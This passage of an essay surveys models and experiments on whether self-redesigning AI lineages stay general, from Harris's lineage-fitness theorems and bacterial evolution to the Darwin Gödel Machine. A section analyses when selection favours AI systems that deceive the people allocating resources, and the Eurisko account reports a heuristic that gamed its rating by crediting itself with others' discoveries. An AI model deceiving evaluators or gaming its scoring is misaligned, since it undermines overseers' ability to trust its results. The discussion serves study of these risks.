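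Each AI program proposes its successors with probabilities that depend on its code. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and that amount is the program's fitness. They might base their decision on test scores, conversations with the AI, or anything else.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model. Suppose each program has only one possible successor, which has half its fitness. Starting from 1, mean fitness then falls to 1/2, 1/4 and so on towards zero. Only one design exists at a time, so the variance in fitness is zero and selection has no effect, while every redesign lowers fitness. Harris admits that it seems odd for a capable AI to design worse successors, but it could do so by mistake, and a temporary loss of fitness may be necessary to reach a better design.

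What matters in the long run is a quantity that Harris calls the *lineage exponent*. Start with one unit of a program and let Z(s) be the total size of its lineage after s generations. The lineage exponent is

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

Each generation multiplies Z by the lineage's mean fitness at that time, so g is the long-run geometric mean of those fitnesses. This limit doesn't always exist, because fitness can rise and fall over longer and longer periods. A lineage whose exponent is clearly higher than every other lineage's eventually takes over.

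Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After five, A's lineage has grown to 15.2 units and B's to 16, and B's lead keeps growing. After the first generation, A's lineage grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation and B's by a factor of 2, and A's own high fitness doesn't affect these rates.

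A program's exponent can't be higher than its parent's, so the harm from a bad change may be permanent. In one of Harris's examples, every program has two equally likely successors, one slightly fitter and one slightly less fit, and the size of the change halves at each step. The first program has a fitness of 1, and a line that always takes the fitter successor approaches 2. A line that takes the less fit successor first can never get above 1, even if it takes the fitter one at every later step. This resembles Philip's worry that whatever catches an AI's attention early on could determine what it becomes. But the halving is an assumption of the example, and real redesign may allow more recovery.

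### Locked copies

Harris proves that mean fitness converges to w*, the highest value that any line of descent can reach or approach, if fitness has an upper limit and a condition called *η-locking* holds. Under η-locking, every program has a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further copies.

The proof compares two groups. Suppose the maximum fitness w* is 2, η is 0.1, and the threshold is 1.9. The first group contains the locked copies with fitness above 1.9, which multiply by more than 1.9 in each generation and never leave the group. The second group contains all other programs. Some have a fitness of 1.9 or less. The rest are unlocked programs with higher fitness, but at least a tenth of their offspring are locked copies that join the first group, so each adds at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 programs to the second.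 The second group therefore multiplies by no more than 1.9, and its share of the population shrinks towards zero. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.9 and 2.

A weaker condition is that every program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself. This keeps the long-run geometric mean of fitness at or above η × w*, but the mean can keep rising and falling forever. If η is 0.1 and w* is 2, the guaranteed level is only 0.2.

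Developers already do something close to locking when they save good versions and keep using them. The share of locked copies approaches 100 per cent, so nearly all the population eventually consists of programs that have stopped redesigning themselves. A shrinking minority may still be finding improvements, which later locked copies preserve. If fitness has no upper limit, the guarantee fails, and a large part of the population can have very low fitness at any time.

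### Selection for deception

High fitness is good for people only if the AIs that receive the most resources are the ones people would want. Harris considers a case where fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the people who hand out resources. The two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive AI is neither more nor less likely than an honest one to design a capable successor. Harris proves that, with η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, each part converges to its maximum.

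Suppose capability can add up to 10 to an AI's fitness and deception can add up to 3. The best honest AI then has a fitness of 10, but the highest reachable fitness is 13. The population's average fitness can get close to 13 only if almost all of the AIs are both very capable and very deceptive.

The result depends on deception bringing in more resources than it loses. If a successful deception gains 2 units and a discovered one loses 10, deception yields a net gain only when evaluators catch it less than one time in six. Above that rate, the same theorem implies that selection would favour honesty, although it would still favour any kind of deception that evaluators caught less often. Harris suggests removing the advantage of fooling people by allocating resources according to objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. As Harris accepts,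 an AI could still find ways to score well without doing what the test was meant to measure.

### Growth regret

Harris's model shows where a population may end up but not how fast it gets there. Lo and Zhao compare the speeds of Darwinian evolution and self-design, using the two-state environment in which a lineage survives longer by hedging its bets. In each generation one of two actions succeeds. The first action succeeds with probability p, and a fraction f of the lineage takes it. Individuals who choose correctly have m offspring and the others have none, so the lineage multiplies by either mf or m(1 − f). Its expected logarithmic growth is

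ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p. If the first action succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the lineage does best when 80 per cent of its members take it. *Growth regret* is the amount of expected growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the environment's probabilities and the lineage's behaviour. The divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are the same. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*.

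For p = 0.8 and f = 0.5, the regret is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19 nats. If successful individuals have two offspring each, a lineage that splits evenly stays the same size. A lineage that splits 80/20 to match the environment grows by about 21 per cent per generation over the long run (e^0.19), and after ten generations it is typically about seven times as large.

### Three ways to adapt

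Lo and Zhao then make a permanent change to p. A small part of the population already has the behaviour that suits the new environment, and the rest still has the old one. Regret can shrink in three ways:

- **Darwinian:** Offspring inherit their parents' behaviour unchanged. The population adapts only as the well-suited minority outgrows everyone else.
- **Lamarckian:** The others also learn. In each generation they close a fraction λ of the gap between their behaviour and the best one, and their offspring start from there.
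- **Agent-directed:** Before learning, the agent generates n variants of itself. Each closes a random part of the gap, up to a fraction ρ, and an outside evaluator picks the best.

In the long run, regret shrinks at a rate of 2Δ under the Darwinian mechanism, where Δ is the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. Under the Lamarckian mechanism the rate is −2 ln(1 − λ). Search adds a further amount, 2G, so agent-directed evolution is always faster than Lamarckian. Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian only if

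λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In Lo and Zhao's main example, p rises from 0.4 to 0.6, which makes Δ about 0.081 and the threshold for λ about 0.078. They set λ to 0.10, so the condition holds. At the start, 1 individual in 10,000 has the best behaviour, and each variant can close at most half of the gap. The table gives the average number of generations over 200,000 simulations.

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
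|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the Darwinian delay comes from waiting for a rare type to spread. Removing the first 90 per cent of the regret takes 125 generations, but reaching 99 per cent takes only 20 more. The model has no mutation, so the population would never adapt if no individual had the right behaviour at the start. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to natural selection. The table also measures time in generations, which differ greatly in length. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, while training a large AI model can take months.

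The condition on λ applies only to the long run. If λ were 0.05, learning would fail the condition but would still remove 99 per cent of the regret in about 45 generations, compared with 145 under Darwinian selection. If λ were 0.01, it would take 223 generations. Very slow learning can therefore be worse than none, because it improves the poorly suited lineage enough to protect it from competition but not enough to make it good.

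### How much more search helps

Generating more variants always speeds up adaptation, but the size of the gain depends on how much of the gap a single variant can close. If one variant can close almost the whole gap (ρ = 1), then G = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Ten variants give a gain about 2.9 times as large as one variant, and a hundred give a gain about 5.2 times as large. G has no upper limit, though each extra variant adds less than the one before.

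If a variant can close at most half the gap, the best of a million variants also closes at most half. In the main example, using unlimited variants instead of one would less than double the overall rate of adaptation. Removing 99 per cent of the regret takes 6.2 generations with one variant and about 3.7 with twenty.

Search also uses resources, so an agent that takes this into account would search less on harder problems. Lo and Zhao calculate the best number of variants when each uses 5 per cent as many resources as a generation of learning. With λ at 0.10, the agent should generate nine variants if one can close almost the whole gap, five if it can close at most half, and three if it can close at most a fifth. If a variant can close no more than 0.5 per cent of the gap, searching isn't worthwhile.

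### Adapting to the wrong target

All these results assume that the evaluator has the right target. Lo and Zhao also prove that with the wrong target, the agent's measured regret shrinks exactly as fast as it would with the right one, and more variants make it shrink faster, but its true regret never reaches zero. For example, if the best behaviour is 0.8 but the evaluator rewards variants for being close to 0.5, true regret settles at the 0.19 nats calculated above.

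Natural selection can still correct the population if one of its lineages has the right behaviour. With an advantage of 0.19 nats per generation, a lineage that starts as 1 individual in 10,000 would make up half the population after about 48 generations. A smaller error in the evaluator does less harm in each generation but lasts much longer. If the evaluator's target were 0.75, the advantage would be only 0.007 nats, and the same growth would take about 1,300 generations.

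An AI that redesigned itself without rivals would have no such competitor. Developers could imitate one by keeping a separate line of systems, selected using a different test, and comparing how the two lines perform in real use.

### Whether selection would keep a lineage general

None of these models has a variable for generality, so their consequences for Philip's question are inferred, not proved by Harris or by Lo and Zhao. The simplest way to make the inference is to let z in the Price equation be the number of subjects an AI can handle.

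Suppose half the AIs in a population are specialists that can handle only programming and the other half are generalists that can handle ten subjects, so the mean is 5.5 subjects per AI. Developers allocate resources by programming skill alone, which gives the specialists a fitness of 2 and the generalists 1.5. After one generation, the mean falls to about 4.9. If developers instead tested all ten subjects and the two fitnesses were swapped, the mean would rise to about 6.1.

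Even if breadth made no difference to fitness, the other term in the equation could reduce it. If each round of edits accidentally destroyed 2 per cent of the remaining untested skills, only about 36 per cent would be left after 50 rounds. The models include no mechanism for restoring lost skills, or for protecting performance on other tasks when fitness depends on only one.

Rewarding many tasks can protect breadth, but it isn't always enough. Harris's theorem on deception would also apply to two useful skills. If programming and medicine each added to fitness and evolved independently, selection would maximise both. But skills often compete for the same resources. Suppose an AI's scores in the two subjects can't add up to more than 10, and programming counts double. An AI with all 10 points in programming would have a fitness of 20, while one with 5 in each would have 15. If developers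 multiplied the scores instead of adding them, the specialist would get 0 and the balanced AI would do best.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) comes closest to modelling this directly. It analyses which differences between situations a language model must track. If two situations never lead to different text in the training data, a model can treat them as the same and still predict that text as well as possible. The simplest model that predicts as well as possible keeps only the distinctions its data require. Pressure for simplicity removes the least useful distinctions first, and the model then fails if a later task depends on them.

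Dalla Riva also shows how selection between models can restore a distinction that training neglects. The experiment used small models that learned to predict code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. Each model's recipe set how much of its training code kept the brackets. The models were tested on whether they predicted valid code better than code with the brackets shuffled. Models trained without brackets scored about 0, those with brackets in 10 per cent of their training code scored 0.46, and those with brackets throughout scored 0.78. When test results determined which recipes multiplied, the average share of code with brackets rose from 47 to 89 per cent in 25 generations.

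So an evaluation can build up an ability that training doesn't directly reward, as long as it tests for that ability. Dalla Riva warns that the theory's assumptions are more plausible for small, controlled populations like this one than for the commercial market in language models.

Narrow selection doesn't always destroy other abilities. In *Directed evolution effectively selects for DNA based physical reservoir computing networks* (2025), networks selected on one computing task remained good at it after selection on another. Selecting on two tasks could also produce networks suited to a third. Selection on one task may therefore partly preserve ability at related tasks, but it wouldn't protect a skill that shares little with the tested tasks.

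Breadth might also survive only in a population of AIs as a whole. If demand for AI services were as unpredictable as the environment in Lo and Zhao's model, selection could favour a mix of specialists over a single generalist.

### What the models leave out

| Model | What it leaves out | Why it matters for self-redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's theorem | New variants, and changes in the fitness of existing ones | Redesign consists of making new variants |
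| Survival of the flattest | Foresight, since mutations are equally likely in every direction | A careful designer would make fewer harmful edits |
| Harris | Communication and strategy among AIs, their reactions to people, and any merging or reuse of old code | Real lineages could copy back an ability they had lost |
| Lo and Zhao | Mutation, and any change in learning ability, search or the evaluator between generations | An agent never gets better at improving itself, so the model can't show whether AI research speeds itself up |
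| Dalla Riva | Shifts in the mix of tasks, and retraining for each separate task | A model that developers retrain for every job could specialise each time |

The largest gap concerns generality of learning, because none of these models combines self-redesign with a continuing supply of new tasks, where the ability to learn would be most valuable. A lineage that can still learn unfamiliar tasks might have a lower fitness today but a higher lineage exponent, because it would keep growing after its rivals had fallen behind. But it has that advantage only if new kinds of task keep arriving. In Harris's model, each program's fitness is fixed, so once a population is close to the maximum, locked copies that never change do as well as anything else. In Lo and Zhao's model, the environment changes permanently only once.

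## What evolving organisms and digital organisms show

Researchers can use models of evolution to explore when selection would preserve generality, and experiments to measure what a lineage keeps. Microbes and self-copying programs reproduce quickly enough for researchers to compare descendants with ancestors from thousands of generations earlier. The results apply to a self-redesigning AI only as far as it shares the conditions of the experiments.

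### Bacteria that live on one sugar

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 almost identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in separate flasks. Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* (2026) reports that the experiment is still running. The only food the original bacteria could use in the flasks was a small amount of glucose. Each day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows back in six or seven generations. They also regularly freeze samples, which they can later revive and compare with their descendants. After 20,000 generations, the bacteria's competitive fitness on glucose had risen by about 70 per cent.

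The ancestors could live on many other foods too. In *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (2000), work published jointly with Lenski, Cooper tested whether their descendants still could. Each well in the test plates held one food and a dye that changes as the cells respire. After 2,000 generations, most or all of the populations had become worse at using nine of the 64 foods. The number was 16 after both 10,000 and 20,000 generations.

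Such losses have two main explanations. In a *trade-off*, which biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy, a mutation that helps the bacteria grow on glucose also harms their growth on something else. In *mutation accumulation*, random mutations damage genes that the bacteria aren't using, and selection doesn't remove the damage because it doesn't affect growth on glucose.

If trade-offs caused the losses, most should come early, when the bacteria are adapting fastest, and separate populations should often share them. If accumulated mutations caused them, the losses should be scattered and come at a steady rate. They should also be far worse in "mutators", populations in which a fault in DNA repair has raised the mutation rate about a hundredfold. Three populations had been mutators for most of the 20,000 generations, but their range of foods was not significantly narrower than that of the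 others. Most of the shared losses had also come early, so Cooper and Lenski concluded that trade-offs were the main cause.

The clearest trade-off involved the sugar ribose. All 12 populations lost the ability to use it within 2,000 generations. Cooper traced the loss to unusually frequent DNA deletions that gave the bacteria a small advantage on glucose.

### A different test gives a different answer

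In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, Leiby and Marx (2014) repeated the dye test and found a similar pattern of losses. But the evolved bacteria also scored worse than their ancestors on glucose, the one food they had certainly become better at using. One population had evolved the ability to feed on citrate but scored no better on it than populations that couldn't. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the dye registered respiration although the bacteria didn't grow. Leiby and Marx concluded that the bacteria had simply become worse at changing the dye.

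Leiby and Marx instead measured growth rates in shaken plates, which were more like the original flasks. After 20,000 generations, the evolved strains grew faster than the ancestor in 165 cases and more slowly in 99. The gains are especially striking because most of these foods had been chosen for the losses they showed in the dye test. By 50,000 generations, losses outnumbered gains by 167 to 119. The table separates mutators from the other strains.

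| Strains | Generation | Faster than the ancestor | Slower than the ancestor | Share slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate | 20,000 | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| Normal mutation rate | 50,000 | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| Mutators | 20,000 | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| Mutators | 50,000 | 39 | 115 | 75% |

By 50,000 generations, five of the seven mutator strains had become worse on nearly every alternative food. One of the two exceptions had become a mutator late. The other fed on the remains of dead cells, so it was still using abilities the rest did not need.

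A second experiment supported the idea that random damage was responsible. Many mutations make proteins less stable, and unstable proteins tend to work better at lower temperatures. When Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C, growth returned in 35 of the 61 cases where the mutators had lost it completely, but in only 6 of 23 cases among the other strains. They caution that researchers would have to test mutations individually to be certain what caused any particular loss.

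Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, accepts that growth rates are the better measure and that the mutators became specialists through accumulated damage, but still attributes the early losses to trade-offs. At the normal rate of about one mutation per thousand generations, a population would accumulate only about 20 neutral mutations in 20,000 generations, too few to explain why separate populations lost the same abilities. All 12 populations also became worse at growing above 40°C and below 20°C.

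Some abilities improved without anyone selecting for them. Nearly all of the bacteria became better at living on acetate, as might be expected, since they release it as they consume glucose. Grant, in *Deconstructing the Correlated Nature of Ancient and Emergent Traits*, found that the bacteria had kept, and even improved, their ability to grow without oxygen after 50,000 generations with no selection for it. Grant's explanation is that growth with and without oxygen are closely linked, so selection for one can maintain the other.

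### Losing an ability without gaining anything

Bacteria that lose an ability through accumulated damage could have kept it and grown just as fast on glucose, which isn't possible when the loss comes from a trade-off. Leiby and Marx conclude that *E. coli* faces relatively little conflict between improving its growth on glucose and continuing to grow well on other foods.

The argument that early goals would turn an AI into a specialist depends on many skills taking substantial resources to keep. But the mutators show that a lineage can also lose skills that take almost no resources to keep. A self-redesigning AI could lose abilities in the same way if its evaluator tests only some of them, because edits or retraining could damage the others without lowering its score.

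However, an AI's edits aren't random, and developers can test its unused abilities and restore an earlier version if necessary. Lenski's lab keeps frozen samples of its bacteria, but the bacteria can't use them to recover abilities they have lost. The more edits an AI makes between full tests, the more it resembles a mutator, a strain with an unusually high mutation rate.

It may be difficult to guess which skills need testing. Leiby and Marx expected the bacteria to do best on foods they process much as they process glucose. But when they compared the chemical reactions each food requires, they found no significant relationship between similarity to glucose and the gains or losses. The bacteria often became worse at using other sugars. If AI skills behave similarly, developers should test a wide sample of them, including some that seem closely related to the system's everyday work.

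Tests can reveal a trade-off but can't remove it. Cooper's dissertation describes an extreme trade-off from the 1960s, when Sol Spiegelman and colleagues selected the virus Qβ for fast copying. They supplied the enzyme that copies it, so the virus no longer needed to infect a cell. It lost 83 per cent of its genome and its ability to infect anything. An AI might similarly delete large parts of itself if its evaluator rewarded speed and other systems supplied whatever it had removed. Unlike the virus, it could save a copy of those parts first.

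### Mutation rates that evolve too low

A lineage can lose particular abilities and still be good at acquiring new ones. Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce useful new variants *evolvability*, the closest thing in these experiments to generality of learning. It depends partly on the mutation rate, because a lineage with too few mutations rarely finds anything better and one with too many keeps damaging what it already has.

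Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, tested whether selection would find the mutation rate that is best for long-term adaptation. They used Avida, a simulated world in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space. Each run started with 3,600 identical programs of 100 instructions and lasted about 15,000 generations. Programs could evolve to perform up to 77 logical operations, and each one doubled the speed at which the program ran.

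Clune and colleagues tried 15 fixed mutation rates, and about 4.6 mutations per copy worked best. At that rate, final fitness was equivalent to 48 doublings of the ancestor's, averaged over 50 runs. They then let the rate evolve. Populations that started at 10 mutations per copy reached the equivalent of only 15 doublings, and those that started at 0.001 reached 4. In both cases, the mutation rate ended far below the best one. When populations started above the best rate, their rate fell straight past it.

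This is because mutation does harm before it brings benefits. At 4.6 mutations per copy, fewer than 1 copy in 100 is free of errors, and most errors that have any effect are harmful. Clune and colleagues put programs with the best mutation rate into competition with otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The non-mutating programs won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations, even though they could never improve again.

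The shape of the fitness landscape also affects how close the mutation rate evolves to its best value. Clune and colleagues built a simpler world in which the best design changed every 300 generations. Populations evolved close to the best mutation rate when each step towards the new design raised fitness, or when they had only a narrow dip in fitness to cross. When they had to cross a wide valley of poor designs, their mutation rate evolved to be orders of magnitude too low.

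To confirm that the delay was responsible, they had programs with the best mutation rate compete 250 times against programs with a quarter of that rate. When both kinds started on the near side of the valley, the low-mutation programs took over in 24 competitions within 300 generations. When one of the high-mutation programs started on the far side, so that there was no delay, the low-mutation programs never took over.

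A self-redesigning AI would have the same problem if it chose its methods of redesign by their immediate scores. A method that proposes bold changes will produce many failures before it finds something much better, so a method that makes only small, safe changes may look better in every short comparison. The AI might then adopt the safe method and stop making progress. But unlike the programs in Avida, it can test designs on spare copies while the working version keeps running, so passing through worse designs on the way to a better one does far less harm. Also unlike them, it can plan ahead and keep using a bold method because it expects a later gain.

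Clune and colleagues note that when engineers use evolution to solve problems, programs that adjust their own mutation rates have worked on simple test problems but usually settled on poor rates for complex ones. They conclude that a high, fixed rate will often do better on complex problems, although engineers still have to find the right value for each one. This is a reason to be cautious about letting an AI control how much it explores, particularly if it judges the results over a short period.

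Changing conditions can sometimes prevent mutation rates from evolving too low. When Clune and colleagues varied which operations earned a reward, mutation rates still evolved too low. But *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, another study with Avida, found that some patterns of change favoured high mutation rates and made mutations more likely to be useful. The useful mutations helped populations readapt to conditions they had met before, while the high rates helped them adapt to completely new ones. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* (Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria, 2019) similarly found that changing environments can make short-term selection favour lineages that explore more.

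### Selection between lineages

Selection can build evolvability more reliably if it acts on whole lineages. Barnett, Meister and Rainey showed this in a three-year experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* (*Experimental evolution of evolvability*, 2025). One type makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of its liquid, while another makes no cellulose. Each lineage had to repeatedly switch between the two types by mutation, with six days to change in one direction and three days in the other.

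The researchers started each round from a single colony of the required type, so the lineage had to produce the next change anew. If it failed, they declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. One of the four groups of eight lineages died out at the 48th switch. In two others, mutators took over, with mutation rates 300 and 350 times normal.

The remaining group evolved a more precise solution. Its successful lineage developed a repeated sequence of seven DNA letters in a gene that controls cellulose production. Cells sometimes slip when they copy repeated DNA, and add or drop a repeat. An extra repeat could disable the gene and turn cellulose production on, and losing that repeat turned production off again. The mutation rate at that point rose about 10,000-fold but stayed normal elsewhere in the genome. Extinctions fell from 26 per cent of lineages per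 switch to 10 per cent.

Barnett and colleagues then gave 32 lineages only 24 hours for each switch and made their populations 30 times smaller. Lineages that made the first switch by dropping their extra repeat all failed at the next one. Those that added repeats survived, and after ten switches they averaged eight extra copies.

The high mutation rate at that spot evolved without direct selection for it. Each mutation spread because it produced the type the bacteria needed at the time. Some of those mutations also happened to make later switches easier, and lineages with them replaced lineages without them. In Clune and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the mutations needed for long-term progress reduced fitness in the short term.

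The two groups of mutators also became better at switching, but mutators in Lenski's flasks eventually lost many of the abilities they weren't using. Raising the mutation rate throughout the genome may therefore increase evolvability but reduce breadth. The repeated sequence avoids most of that loss because it makes only one part of the genome easy to change. Software designers similarly put settings that often need changing in a separate file.

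Developers could select AI lineages by how well their descendants adapt to new tasks, and abandon those that repeatedly fail. But the bacteria only had to switch between the same two states, which an AI could do by saving both versions and loading the one it needed. Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived" and expect such strict selection on lineages to be uncommon in nature, except perhaps among microbes that have to keep evading a host's immune system.

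There was some evidence of a wider benefit. Switches that used the repeated sequence brought additional mutations in 19 of 91 cases, versus 10 of 167 for other switches. At least some of these extra mutations were useful, probably because a lineage that switched early had more time to adapt to other features of its surroundings. This benefit is still much narrower than an ability to learn unfamiliar tasks.

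Selecting strongly for one function can make another easier to evolve. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers selected strongly for a yellow fluorescent protein and then selected for a different colour. The strongly selected proteins had become better at withstanding mutations and evolved the new colour more quickly. However, the second task was very similar to the first.

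### Changing goals with shared parts

A system is *modular* if it consists of nearly independent parts that each do a particular job. Modular systems are often easier to change because an engineer can replace one part without disturbing the rest. To study how modularity might evolve, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated networks that had to reach a given goal. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* recounts that simulations with a constant goal usually produced networks that were not modular. Even a network that started with separate modules soon evolved connections between them that raised its fitness.

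Kashtan and Alon then changed the goal repeatedly but kept the same subtasks. For example, a network might first have to detect whether two patterns are both present, and later whether at least one of them is. Both goals require recognising the same two patterns. The networks evolved a module for each subtask, and when the goal switched, they could adapt quickly by changing the connections between modules.

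Changing goals can separate things that a constant goal leaves mixed. Suppose a network's output is *ax + by*, and the output should always equal *x*. If *x* and *y* are both 1 throughout evolution, any weights that satisfy *a + b* = 1 will work, including 0.5 and 0.5. Now suppose the environment sometimes changes so that *x* is 1 and *y* is −1. The weights must then also satisfy *a − b* = 1. Only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 work in both environments, and with these weights the network ignores the irrelevant input *y*.

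In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) modeled the process mathematically. Their model suggests why goals that change in this way can produce modules rapidly and make evolution much faster than it is under a constant goal.

The result depends on the details of the simulation. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports a model in which the target alternated but modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the target changed. The evidence from real bacteria is also uncertain. Alon's group reported a link between variable habitats and modular metabolism, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* revisited the question because other researchers had doubts.

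Modules may evolve even when goals don't keep changing. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* simulated gene networks that had to produce new patterns of activity while preserving their old ones. Modules evolved because they prevented the new patterns from interfering with the old. This requirement is closer to what developers would want from a general AI, which has to learn new tasks without losing its existing skills. Developers could create the same pressure by rejecting any edit that damaged an old skill.

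An AI's work often changes in the way Kashtan and Alon describe, since writing a program and analysing an experiment share subtasks such as planning and checking for mistakes. An AI could also divide itself into modules deliberately, without waiting for selection to do it. But if its evaluator used the same tests every time, the AI might keep connections between modules that raised its current score but made later changes harder.

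Developers would need varied tests to notice this. University of Vermont's *One and done not enough PNAS study challenges traditional biological research* describes another simulation study. In it, the researcher Frati compares measuring evolvability in one environment to using a single subject to judge an AI's ability to learn. The study found that a population's history and starting point affect how it evolves, so a lineage that adapts quickly to one new environment may adapt slowly to the next.

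## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built at Stanford around 1980, was the best-known early program that could rewrite its own rules. The rules were heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding and developing promising ideas. Eurisko stored them in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so one heuristic could alter another or itself. Lenat tried it in several fields, including mathematics and chip design. Its most famous success was in a version of the game *Traveller* in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Its fleets won the American championship in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982. Lenat removed the program's bad ideas along the way, and gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit.

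Eurisko's self-editing went less well. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Lenat had to stop Eurisko from editing a small part of its code. Lenat and John Seely Brown later argued that Eurisko's predecessor, AM, did well in mathematics because it wrote its ideas as very short Lisp programs, where a small change often produces another meaningful idea. Heuristics are more complicated, so small changes to them usually produce nonsense. Language models have removed much of this obstacle, because they can read a program and write a change that usually runs.

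### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The proof-based Gödel machine accepts an edit only after proving that it will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. (This is Jenny Zhang of the University of British Columbia, who also led the later work on hyperagents.) Their machine starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. It then repeats the following cycle 80 times:

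1. The machine picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains only the original agent. Agents with high scores and few working children are the most likely choices, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a feature that might have helped.
3. The parent adds that feature to its own code, and the result is the child.
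4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, and then more if it does well enough on those.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the machine discards it.

Zhang and colleagues ran the machine separately on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix real problems in open-source Python projects, and in Polyglot, it must solve exercises in several programming languages. The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot.

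The Polyglot search used only 50 of the benchmark's 225 tasks, and the score on those 50 rose further, from 14 to 38 per cent. If the best agent repeated that 38 per cent in the full test, it solved about 29 per cent of the other 175 tasks, compared with 14 per cent for the original agent. Scores on the tasks that guided the search therefore overstated the improvement, but the agent still solved about twice as many of the tasks that had no influence on its selection.

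Most of the new features were practical. The original editing tool could only show or replace a whole file, but later agents could view specific lines and replace specific text. Some later agents also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best one.

Two control experiments help explain the gains. In one, the original agent wrote every edit, and progress soon levelled off, so the later agents must have been better at making improvements as well as at solving the tasks. In the other, the machine had no archive and always edited its latest version, so one bad edit made all later progress harder. With the archive, the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through a version that scored worse than its parent. A machine that kept only improvements would have discarded both versions. Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers, also led the Avida experiment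 in which populations got stuck because they couldn't pass through worse designs to reach better ones.

### What carries over when the language model stays frozen

These edits changed only the agent's scaffold and left the language model's weights frozen. Most of what makes such an agent general, including its knowledge of law, chemistry and dozens of programming languages, is in the weights. Since scaffold edits are easy to reverse and can't erase anything in the weights, these experiments are a fairly easy test of whether a system stays general when it modifies itself.

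A scaffold can still become specialised to the model it evolved with or to the tasks used to select it. Zhang and colleagues tested for both. When they replaced the older Claude model used in the search with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original scaffold. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 33.0 and 23.0 per cent.

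Scaffolds transferred less evenly between benchmarks. The scaffold that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the one that evolved on Polyglot itself. But the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so evolving on them may not favour the skills needed to find a fault in a large project.

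Zhang and colleagues also evolved an agent using only the Python tasks in Polyglot. It became slightly better at Python than an agent evolved on all the languages, and somewhat worse at the other languages. This is a mild form of the specialisation that Philip worried about. But the Python-only agent still did much better than the original agent in the other languages, so most of what it had learned from Python was useful elsewhere.

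### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at rewriting itself, because rewriting itself is a programming task. *Hyperagents* points out that the same wouldn't be true of poetry, since an agent could become a better poet without getting better at editing its code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also depended on a procedure, written by people for coding, that determined what kind of change each parent agent should make. The agents couldn't edit this procedure.

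A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including itself. The researchers kept the archive and the frozen language model but removed the fixed procedure for finding improvements, so each hyperagent could change how it looked for them. On Polyglot, this more general design did about as well as the Darwin machine, with its score rising from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent.

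The researchers then evolved hyperagents on two jobs at once. The first was to predict whether a conference had accepted an AI research paper. The second was to write reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. An agent that failed the first few tasks in either job got zero for all the remaining tasks in both, so it couldn't score well by abandoning one job for the other.

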